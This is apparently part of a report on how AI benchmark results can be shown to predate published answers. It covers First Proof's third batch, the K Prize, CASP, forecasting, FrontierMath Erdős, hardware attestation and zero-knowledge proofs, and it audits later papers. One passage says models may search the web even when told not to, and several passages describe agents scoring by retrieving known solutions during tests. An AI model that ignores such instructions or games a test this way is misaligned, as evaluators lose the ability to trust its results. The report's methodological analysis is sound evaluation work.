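The organisers kept the design for the third batch, which ran from August to October 2026. They tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, again giving each one 24 hours. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. The organisers published everything at 3 p.m. US Eastern time on 14 October, this time specifying the hour and time zone.

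Under the revised rules, the problems could have proofs of up to 12 pages. Reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with poor citations no longer had to be put in the same category as one with a small error. Each correctness score lay between −1 and 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. A system that submitted nothing got zero.

The negative scores reward systems for recognising their own failures. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, a system that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 when it submits, which is positive only if p is above one half. Anthropic's harness, Siege, held back five of its ten answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, web search was on for three of the five systems.

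| System | Main model | Problems passed | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 | On |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | On |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | On |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 not submitted | Off |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | Off |

Every problem had at least one correct solution. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, so their June scores were seven and five, respectively. The problems and the scoring had changed, so comparing the two batches does not measure improvement precisely.

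The cost also fell. GPT-6 Astra's answers cost $36, about $5 for each problem solved. ProofCouncil solved two more problems but spent $1,888, which is $1,852 more. The organisers worry that such sums could become a barrier to mathematical research.

Humanize was the first entry built on an open-weight model, one that anybody can download. Organisers with enough hardware could run such a model on their own machines with the network disconnected, so no question would reach a vendor and no hint could come back. But Humanize solved nothing, at a cost of about $2,000, so in October this extra protection was available only for systems well behind the leaders. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists only publicly available models, as in June. The next batch is due in the first half of January 2027 and will test open-weight systems separately.

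### Collecting the questions after the deadline

In the K Prize, a programming contest, the organisers collect the questions after entrants have submitted their finished systems.

Konwinski (2024), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, announced the prize in December 2024, offering $1 million to the first open-source system to solve 90% of a new version of SWE-bench. SWE-bench tests whether a system can fix real faults that users have reported in popular GitHub projects. The original test is public and comes from the same code repositories that AI developers use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described even a widely used, checked version as increasingly contaminated.

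The contest takes three steps:

1. Entrants upload their code and open-weight models to the competition site Kaggle before the deadline.
2. The organisers close submissions and gather new problems from GitHub.
3. They run the stored entries on these problems.

Nobody has to prove when the system produced an output, because the system could not change after the deadline. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, argues more generally that generative models need a steady supply of new tasks and that contests like those on Kaggle can provide it.

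Konwinski's *K Prize round one closed; what's next* reports that 616 teams entered the first round. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. The entries used the smaller open models of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It also doesn't measure how much contamination had raised scores on the original SWE-bench. Measuring that would require running the same frozen entries on old and new problems of equal difficulty.

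The order of events protects the test only if both the fault report and its repair were written after the deadline. A programmer may have described the repair in a discussion months before anyone merged it into the project. An entrant who alone knows about a fault could also train a system on its repair, then report the fault on GitHub after the deadline. Organisers can make this unlikely to work by drawing on many projects and not announcing which ones.

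A system is frozen only if someone other than its developer holds a copy of it, or at least a hash. This is easy with open weights, but a company with a closed model would have to entrust its most valuable files to the organisers, and it would gain little over letting them run the model themselves.

### Protein structures

Biologists have used blind prediction for more than 30 years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape by experiment can take months or years, while the sequence of the chain is usually known from the start. In 1994, John Moult and colleagues began the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which takes place every two years:

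1. Laboratories that have solved a structure, or are about to, give CASP the sequence and keep the structure private.
2. The organisers publish the sequences over several months.
3. Automatic servers usually have three days to return a predicted structure, and teams of people have about three weeks.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing who made them.

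CASP doesn't need to run the predictors' software, because every prediction arrives on the organisers' server before the structure is public. It is a private submission, with the safeguard that a computer can do most of the marking. One common score, GDT_TS, lays the predicted structure over the real one and counts the amino acids that end up close to their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

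where Pₓ is the percentage within x ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction with 55%, 80%, 90% and 95% at the four distances scores 80. With a formula like this, there is no dispute about minor and major revisions.

Structures sometimes leak early because a laboratory posts a preprint or shows its structure at a conference, or because a rival publishes the structure of a nearly identical protein. The usual remedy is to cancel the target. If the date of the leak is known, assessors can instead keep the predictions that arrived before it, such as those from the servers. Cancelling targets works for CASP because it has dozens of them, but a mathematics test with ten problems would lose a tenth of its questions each time.

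The three-day limit for servers also leaves less time for a leak to do harm. CASP then lets the human teams see the servers' predictions, so the organisers control how the entrants influence one another.

In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein structure that had not yet been solved, so the answer could not have been copied. Andrei Lupas and his colleagues in Germany had spent about ten years trying to work out the structure from their X-ray data, and the prediction allowed them to finish. Because they used the prediction to produce the reference structure, the concern became whether the reference was independent of it. The X-ray data still provided a separate check, since a wrong shape would not have matched them.

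CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) runs the same kind of test every week. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, releases new entries on Wednesdays but publishes their sequences on the Saturday before. CAMEO sends a selection of these sequences to registered servers and scores the predictions once the structures are released. It leaves out sequences that closely match a structure already in the archive, because a server could look up that structure.

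The window of about four days leaves little time for leaks after the sequences appear, though a structure may already be in a preprint by then. CAMEO also gives a developer dozens of results in a month. But it depends on an archive that publishes its questions and answers on a fixed schedule, and mathematical proofs have no similar archive.

### Forecasts

In a forecasting benchmark, later events determine the correct answers. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, publishes new questions every two weeks about future outcomes, such as election results and share prices. Entrants submit a probability for each question, and the organisers wait for the outcomes.

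A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p = q. An entrant therefore gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability.

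The answer may exist before the public learns it. A government statistics office knows the November unemployment rate before publishing it, and the staff could leak it. A careful organiser either closes the question before the office collects its data or trusts the office to keep the rate secret. A system can also copy the current public odds from a betting market, which involves no leaked answer but doesn't show that the system can forecast.

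Some researchers avoid waiting for future events by asking a model about events that happened after its training cutoff. Information about the outcome can still reach the model through web search, because a page that appears to predate the event may contain later edits, and the search engine may rank pages by what turned out to matter.

The wait can last years. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a program that tries to spot new research topics early. In September and October 2026, its developers sealed lists of predictions, most of which they will judge against publications from 2028. They expect those results in early 2029, and the results of one later bet in early 2030. By then, the program may be long out of date.

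The same project shows how easily a developer can freeze output from the wrong version of a program. An audit on 7 October found that none of the first four lists came from the exact version used in the published benchmark. The developers sealed two more lists from the correct version the same day, and they base their claims about future performance only on those two.

One of the two lists uses only data up to 30 June 2025, but its seal dates from 7 October 2026, more than 15 months later. The seal proves that the list existed before any event after that date. For the months in between, readers must trust that the program used no newer data and that nobody chose its settings with those months in mind. The other list uses a snapshot from 30 June 2026 with updates to 6 October, so its gap is one day.

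### Problems that nobody has solved

An evaluator can also ask questions with no known answer. FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. According to Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the conjectures, and each has a formal statement in Lean. The benchmark therefore needs neither sealed solutions nor referees.

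In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. The other four models resolved none, so the results separate GPT-6 Astra from them but don't show which of the four came closest.

OpenAI had not published prices for the unreleased model, so the evaluators set the budget using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that were supposed to stop at $300 continued to between $545 and $572. The model disproved a third conjecture, but the evaluators left that result out of the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

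Timing matters again if someone else posts a proof during the 72 hours, but a daily search for new results on the 68 conjectures would be enough to find the affected attempts.

### Proving which model produced an output

None of these designs lets a company keep its model secret, run it on its own computers and still prove to outsiders what the model did. Two techniques from computer security can do part of this by showing that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output.

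Suppose a developer publishes a timestamped hash of a model's weights before Ta, the time the answers become public, and later proves that the same model wrote a solution when given only the question. Neither the weights nor the input could have contained the answer, so it doesn't matter when the run took place.

This does not prevent selection. A developer who has read the answer can run the frozen model 1,000 times, keep a correct draft and truthfully prove that the old model wrote it. The developer therefore still has to commit in advance to the prompt and the number of runs, and also to the source of the random numbers, because models choose their words partly at random.

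#### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the owner of the machine can't normally read or change. Remote attestation is the report that such a chip gives to an outsider:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads. That software can in turn hash the model's weights, the prompt and the output.
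3. The outsider sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number, and the outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

Like the hash of a recent Bitcoin block, the random number sets an earliest date for the report, and a timestamp sets the latest.

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, supports this kind of protection with little slowdown. In 2024 tests, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries to language models, and almost none for the largest model they tried, which had 70 billion parameters. A leading model runs on many chips at once, so the report has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

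This design is weakest against someone with physical access to the server. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers used equipment that cost under $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered keys that Intel chips use to sign attestation reports, which let them forge reports. Ordinary users of a cloud service may accept this risk, because an attacker would have to get into the data centre. In this case, the company with a motive to cheat owns the data centre, so it should run the model on machines in someone else's data centre if it wants outsiders to believe its reports.

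#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment c to the secret weights W. For an input x and an output y, the developer then proves that some weights W match c and satisfy y = f(W, x), where f is the model's calculation. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

The difficulty is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Using zkLLM, a 2024 system, Sun, Li and Zhang proved one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over about 2,000 tokens. Producing the proof took just under 15 minutes on a single graphics chip, while the model itself does such a pass in about a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

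ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated 470,000 tokens for First Proof's second batch. At zkLLM's speed, a proof covering that many tokens would take about 57 hours for a model with 13 billion parameters. If the work grows in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about six months on one chip. ProofCouncil generated 40 times as many tokens. Many chips can share the work, but long documents add to it because each new token depends on all the earlier text. At that speed, a developer could realistically produce a zkLLM proof for one short final answer, but hardly for a whole search for a mathematical proof.

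Neither technique shows how the weights were trained. If a model was trained on a leaked answer before the developer published the hash, its run would still pass every check.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What outsiders have to trust | Main cost | Unreleased models | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers run the systems (First Proof, second and third batches) | The organisers and, for closed models, the vendor | Referees and model use | Possible, but First Proof excludes them | Any that experts can grade |
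| Questions collected after the deadline (K Prize) | The organisers, and the dates of the new questions | Fresh questions for every round | Only if the developer hands over the model | Fields that keep producing checkable tasks |
| Blind prediction (CASP, CAMEO) | The laboratories and the organisers' clock | Little beyond the experiments | Yes, since only predictions leave the company | Measurements that are about to become public |
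| Forecasts | The organisers' clock | Waiting, sometimes for years | Yes | Future events with a clear outcome |
| Open problems with formal checking (FrontierMath Erdős) | The evaluator, the formal statement and the search for rival solutions | Many failed attempts | Yes, with the developer's cooperation | Conjectures that somebody can state in Lean |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access | A few per cent of the running time | Yes | Any |
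| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Hundreds of times the computing or more | Yes, but expensive for large models | Any, if the output is short |

For research-level proofs, the organiser-run test has the best record so far. It covers timing, human help and selection, and the code, logs and referees' reports that support its claims are open to inspection. Blind prediction and forecasting give equally good evidence of timing for less money, but they don't show whether a person helped. CASP accepts this limitation and has a separate category for human teams.

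With attestation, organisers could one day run their test on unreleased models. A company would run its model in a protected area on a third party's machines, and the organisers would send the questions and receive a signed report with each answer. The company could keep its weights secret, and the organisers would know that the answers came from a model fixed beforehand.

A simpler arrangement is already possible. The organisers send a company the questions at an agreed hour, before anyone else has seen them, require the outputs the same day, and only then publish the questions and answers. The company's staff could still help the model, but they would have an afternoon to do it, whereas the February entrants had more than a week.

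## Judging outputs produced after the answers were published

Most runs of a public test happen after its answers are published, because the questions stay online and developers keep releasing new systems. A timestamp can only confirm that such a run was late, so the evaluator needs other evidence that the reference answer did not reach the model or its operators. The best evidence is that the model predates the answers, followed by records of what the system looked up, and then comparisons of its scores on old and new questions. The weakest evidence is how closely the output resembles the reference answer.

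### The age of the model

If a developer posted a model's weights before the reference answers came out, those weights cannot contain anything learned from the answers. To check this, an evaluator hashes the downloaded files and compares the hash with one that somebody outside the developer recorded before the answers came out. This is easy for a popular model, since many people have copies. Users often compress the weights to run them on smaller machines, which changes the hash. An evaluator who does this should start from the original files and publish the compression command.

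As with systems frozen before the questions exist, the run can then take place years later. It needs a computer with no network connection, and outsiders can repeat it. The prompts and code around the model also need a date, because someone who has read the answers can tailor them to those answers. The weights have to be older than Ta, not just Tr, because a model from January 2026 could still have learned from the sketch on Hairer's homepage.

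Researchers also use a model's age to rule out memorisation of other material. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) tests whether an agent can prove theorems in a formal language called Minilang. The model behind the agent predates the public release of the Minilang proof collection, so the model cannot have memorised it.

Outsiders cannot hash the weights of a closed model, so evaluators usually cite its training cutoff. The developer states this date, and nobody else can see the training data to check it. The date often covers only the main body of training text, and later fine-tuning can use newer material. An evaluator can ask the model about events after the cutoff. If it describes them accurately, the stated date is wrong or incomplete. If it can't, a particular proof may still have been in its training data.

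A closed model's public release date is better evidence, provided the company still serves the same version. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, eight days before the First Proof solutions came out, so the version released that day cannot have learned from them.

A developer can also have a solution before the public does. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical questions that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been answered. For 55 of them, the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics, usually one from OpenAI. OpenAI's next model may have been trained on its predecessor's proofs, even if the public text in its training data predates their publication.

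Yao and colleagues therefore report a second score for each model, which leaves out problems that the same company's models had solved and those with a known solution from before the cutoff. Of the 40 answered problems in their main test, 15 remain for an OpenAI model with a cutoff of 30 June 2026, compared with 30 for an Anthropic model. The same concern applies to First Proof. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote correct proofs before 13 February, so a later model from either company could have learned from those proofs even if its public training data ended on the 12th.

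### Searches during the run

Yao and colleagues also measured how much live web access changes the results. Seven AI agents attempted the 40 problems, with three hours per problem to produce a Lean proof that two separate checkers accepted. The agents worked first without any retrieval, then with sources as they stood before 6 January 2026 (a week before the earliest solution), and then with the live web. The table shows how many problems each agent solved when the researchers kept prompting it to continue.

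| Model | No retrieval | Older sources only | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The older sources made almost no difference, which suggests that the live web did not help mainly by providing background reading. Agents with the live web succeeded 181 times, counting a second set of runs in which they could stop early. In 167 of these successes, the agent had opened a page that contained or led to a known solution, though it might have solved a few of those problems anyway.

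For example, a Google DeepMind agent had solved Erdős problem 152, and the Lean proof has been public since 3 April. None of the 28 attempts without live web access succeeded, while 11 of the 14 with access did. All 11 successes came after the agent making the attempt had opened the problem's page or its forum thread, which links to the proof.

Hints short of a full solution can also raise a score. Before running a multi-agent system on its test, *EULER* (2026) searched the test for clues and found substantial ones in 23 cases. After 18 tasks were replaced and five other routes to an answer were blocked, the system averaged 12.8 confirmed results. Restoring the 23 items raised the average by 2.1, mostly because of matching titles and direct clues to known counterexamples. This test is useful because it compares the same system with and without the leaks.

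Older question sets tend to be more exposed to leakage. Wang and colleagues found some leakage in every benchmark they examined. Nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an early set of medical exam questions, had answers that were retrievable from the web.

Turning off web access is the most reliable remedy, but the evaluator has to do it outside the model, because the model may search even when told not to. A vendor's server may also run searches while the evaluator's computer is offline. Yao and colleagues sent all requests through a gateway that removed server-side search tools.

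Blocking individual sites is less reliable. Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, but Briefly's *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests* reports that their further experiments pointed to other possible sources. Using a fixed collection of older pages avoids this problem and still lets the system read the literature. It also makes a test repeatable. Chen (2026) points out that live pages change and commercial search services do not disclose how they find results, so two runs a month apart may not be comparable.

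If the system uses the live web, the log should include the search results as well as its queries and the pages it opened. The short extract beside a link can reveal a yes-or-no answer or the name of the key lemma even if the system never opens the page.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

An evaluator can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. A large drop on the newer questions suggests that the model had memorised some of the older ones.

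MathArena, a project started by Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues in 2025, tests models on mathematics contests as soon as the questions come out, including the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has two 15-question papers each year. The project found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME. Most models scored about 10 to 20 percentage points higher on it than their results on the 2025 papers would predict. For QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, the excess was nearly 60 points.

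Scores can also drop because the newer questions are harder, so MathArena used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. Suppose a model solves 12 of 15 questions on the old paper, matching a student at the top 5% mark, and 9 on the new one. If a student at the same rank got 9 on the new paper, difficulty explains the whole drop. If that student got 11, difficulty explains only one question of the three-question drop.

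This adjustment assumes that the contestants were about equally strong in both years and that people and models find the same questions hard. With 30 questions a year and a success rate of about 70%, chance alone gives the difference between two years a standard deviation of about 12 points, so an excess of 15 points in one model could easily be luck, but one of nearly 60 could not. The pattern across many models is more convincing, but they all answered the same questions, so it is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

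New questions can also be similar to old ones. Some of the 2025 AIME questions closely resembled problems already online, so even a test on the day of the contest was not completely free of contamination.

MathArena later added contests that require full proofs. Human judges gave the best publicly available models just under 40% of the points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. By July 2026, two companies were announcing full marks. Once a model solves nearly everything on both the old and new papers, comparing its scores no longer shows whether it has memorised any answers.

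*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the idea to web research, with 335 questions that depend on facts published within the previous 90 days. Every agent scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on the older BrowseComp benchmark. The new questions may be harder, but a uniform increase in difficulty would not explain why the ranking of the models also changed.

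### Resemblance to the reference answer

An output that reaches the right result by a different route from the reference answer is some evidence against copying. A similar route is much weaker evidence of copying, because a problem may have only one natural approach, or an earlier paper may have suggested the same approach to everyone. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites Terence Tao's view that contamination is a matter of degree. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data; towards the other, it combines known results in ways that can count as real research.

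Taking a different route from the published solution can be stronger evidence of independence than taking the same route is of copying. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of independent correct proofs and 95% of copied ones follow the published solution's route. Finding that route then favours copying by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.2, while finding a different one favours independence by 20/5, or 4. But this assumes that copiers rarely disguise their work. If they change the route half the time, a different route favours copying by 50/20, or 2.5.

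A model can rename every variable, reorder the lemmas and rewrite each sentence of a published solution in seconds, so a text-matching program will find only careless copying. Shared mistakes, odd labels or unnecessary steps are stronger evidence of copying when they survive the rewriting.

A different route from the official solution also has to produce a valid proof. On 14 February, Althofer and Wolz had ChatGPT compare their ten First Proof drafts with the official solutions. Most of the routes differed, but often because the drafts failed. On problem 7, for example, their draft proved a different statement under a stronger assumption. The comparison also listed what each draft was missing. Anyone with such a list could ask a model to fill the gaps one by one. The repaired proof might depend on the official solution throughout, even if it kept its original route and copied no sentences.

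A result stronger than the reference answer must include work beyond that answer. According to the same comparison, the official proof of problem 6 gives the constant c = 1/42, where larger is better. Althofer and Wolz listed 3/40 five days later, so their result cannot be a paraphrase of the official proof. But it is not independent of published work, because they started from OpenAI's proof.

Errors can be better evidence of independence than good ideas. The write-up of Corneli's sprint has an arXiv stamp of 14 February, but according to a note inside, he built the file on the 17th, when the official solutions had been public for more than three days. It still contains his wrong answer to problem 1, which someone who had used the official solution would almost certainly have corrected. We can infer little from this about his other nine answers, because a person can consult some solutions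 and not others.

### Later papers that used First Proof

*RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on the first ten problems made after the answers were published. The system, Research Math Agents, keeps a structured record of unfinished steps and repeatedly sends them to a language model for repair. For these problems it used Claude Opus 4.6. At least three mathematicians judged each proof without knowing which system had written it. They unanimously accepted eight proofs and rejected one, and the verdict on the remaining one was inconclusive.

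Zhao and colleagues describe several safeguards. They cite a training cutoff of August 2025 for Opus 4.6. Each model call started without memory of earlier conversations, and the software blocked access to stored solutions from previous runs. The system could search the web, but a person reviewed every page before its contents entered the research record and rejected any that revealed a solution or the strategy behind it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this "excludes exposure" through pretraining and retrieval.

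There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 did not see the official solutions in pretraining. The training cutoff is Anthropic's own statement, but the model's public release date supports the same conclusion. The same graders found no correct proofs when Opus 4.6 worked without the new system. A model that had memorised the official solutions would probably have got at least one right.

The claim about retrieval depends on the reviewer, who had to know the solution to recognise a hint and who also decided which pages the system could read. Letting through a page with a useful lemma and rejecting a distracting one could unintentionally guide the search. Zhao and colleagues kept records of the reviewed addresses, which would let an outsider check those decisions. A safer conclusion would be "We found no page that revealed a solution."

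Neither safeguard covers the design of the system. The system checks whether a proof has misread the problem in a way that makes it trivial. This is sensible for any problem, but it also matches a failure that the First Proof organisers had described in their comments on problem 2, where models let the function W vary. There is no evidence that the designers had that problem in mind, but only a version of the prompts from before 13 February could rule it out.

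Experts accepted eight of the system's proofs, and the late timing weakens this result least. It does not show that the system would have beaten the February entrants. The same graders accepted five of Google DeepMind's proofs and three of OpenAI's, but unlike the new proofs, those existed by the time the answers were released.

Small differences in such scores can also come from the graders. On First Proof's second batch, Zhao and colleagues report eight passes for their system and seven for ProofCouncil. Their panel gave the UCLA system three passes, whereas the organisers had given it five, a larger difference than the one-problem lead over ProofCouncil.

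*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports late runs on the second and third batches with stricter control of searches. Both runs were offline, and an audit of the third-batch logs found no searches. The third-batch run used GPT-6 Astra, which the First Proof organisers had tested in early October, before they published the solutions on 14 October. If OpenAI served the same version both times, it cannot have trained that version on the published solutions.

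The second-batch run is harder to defend. It took place from 13 to 17 September, three months after the solutions came out, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the one OpenAI had entered in June. When the system failed to solve problem 4 within its time limit, the experimenters restarted it without the limit and made it consult a model about its overall approach. They could have read the solution by then. The paper discloses this intervention, but the result is not evidence of what the system could do alone.

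The reported count of nine solutions in each batch also comes from the system's own AI verifier. No expert has graded the third-batch proofs, so they cannot be ranked against ProofCouncil's nine, which expert referees accepted.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* used First Proof to test proof checking instead of proof writing, with 11 valid proofs and 10 flawed ones. It discarded and repeated any run with a mention of First Proof in its log. This excludes runs in which the model openly searched for First Proof, but not runs in which it drew on memorised discussions. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws, and the paper suggests that the model may have learned from public First Proof material. A better prompt or a stronger model could also explain the result.

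The paper's checking agent judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, and so did a simpler method that reads one sentence at a time. The paper's claim that its agent outperforms every baseline therefore does not hold for overall accuracy. The agent did better on the ten flawed proofs, rejecting all of them, while the simpler method accepted one.

### Wording for a late run

The conclusion should be no stronger than the evidence for it:

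| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Open weights from before first exposure, no network, and outsiders can repeat the run with only the question | "The published answer could not have influenced this result." |
| A closed model that was public before the release, with web access off and complete logs | "We know of no way in which the published answer could have reached the system." |
| A stated cutoff and reviewed searches | "We found no sign that the system used the published answer." |
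| A stated cutoff and unrecorded web access | "The system gave a correct answer after the solution was public." |

An evaluator can then give the details in a short statement:

> We ran [system] on [test] from [date] to [date]. The organisers had published the reference answers on [date], so we do not claim that our outputs came first. The developer released this version of the model on [date] and says that its training data end in [month]. We could not check what later fine-tuning used. The system had [no web access / access only to sources from before [date] / live web access]. We reviewed its complete search log and found [number] pages that contained a solution or a substantial hint. [People] had read the reference answers before the run, and their role in the run was [description]. We fixed the prompts on [date] and made [number] attempts at each problem. [Graders] judged [number] of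 [total] outputs correct.
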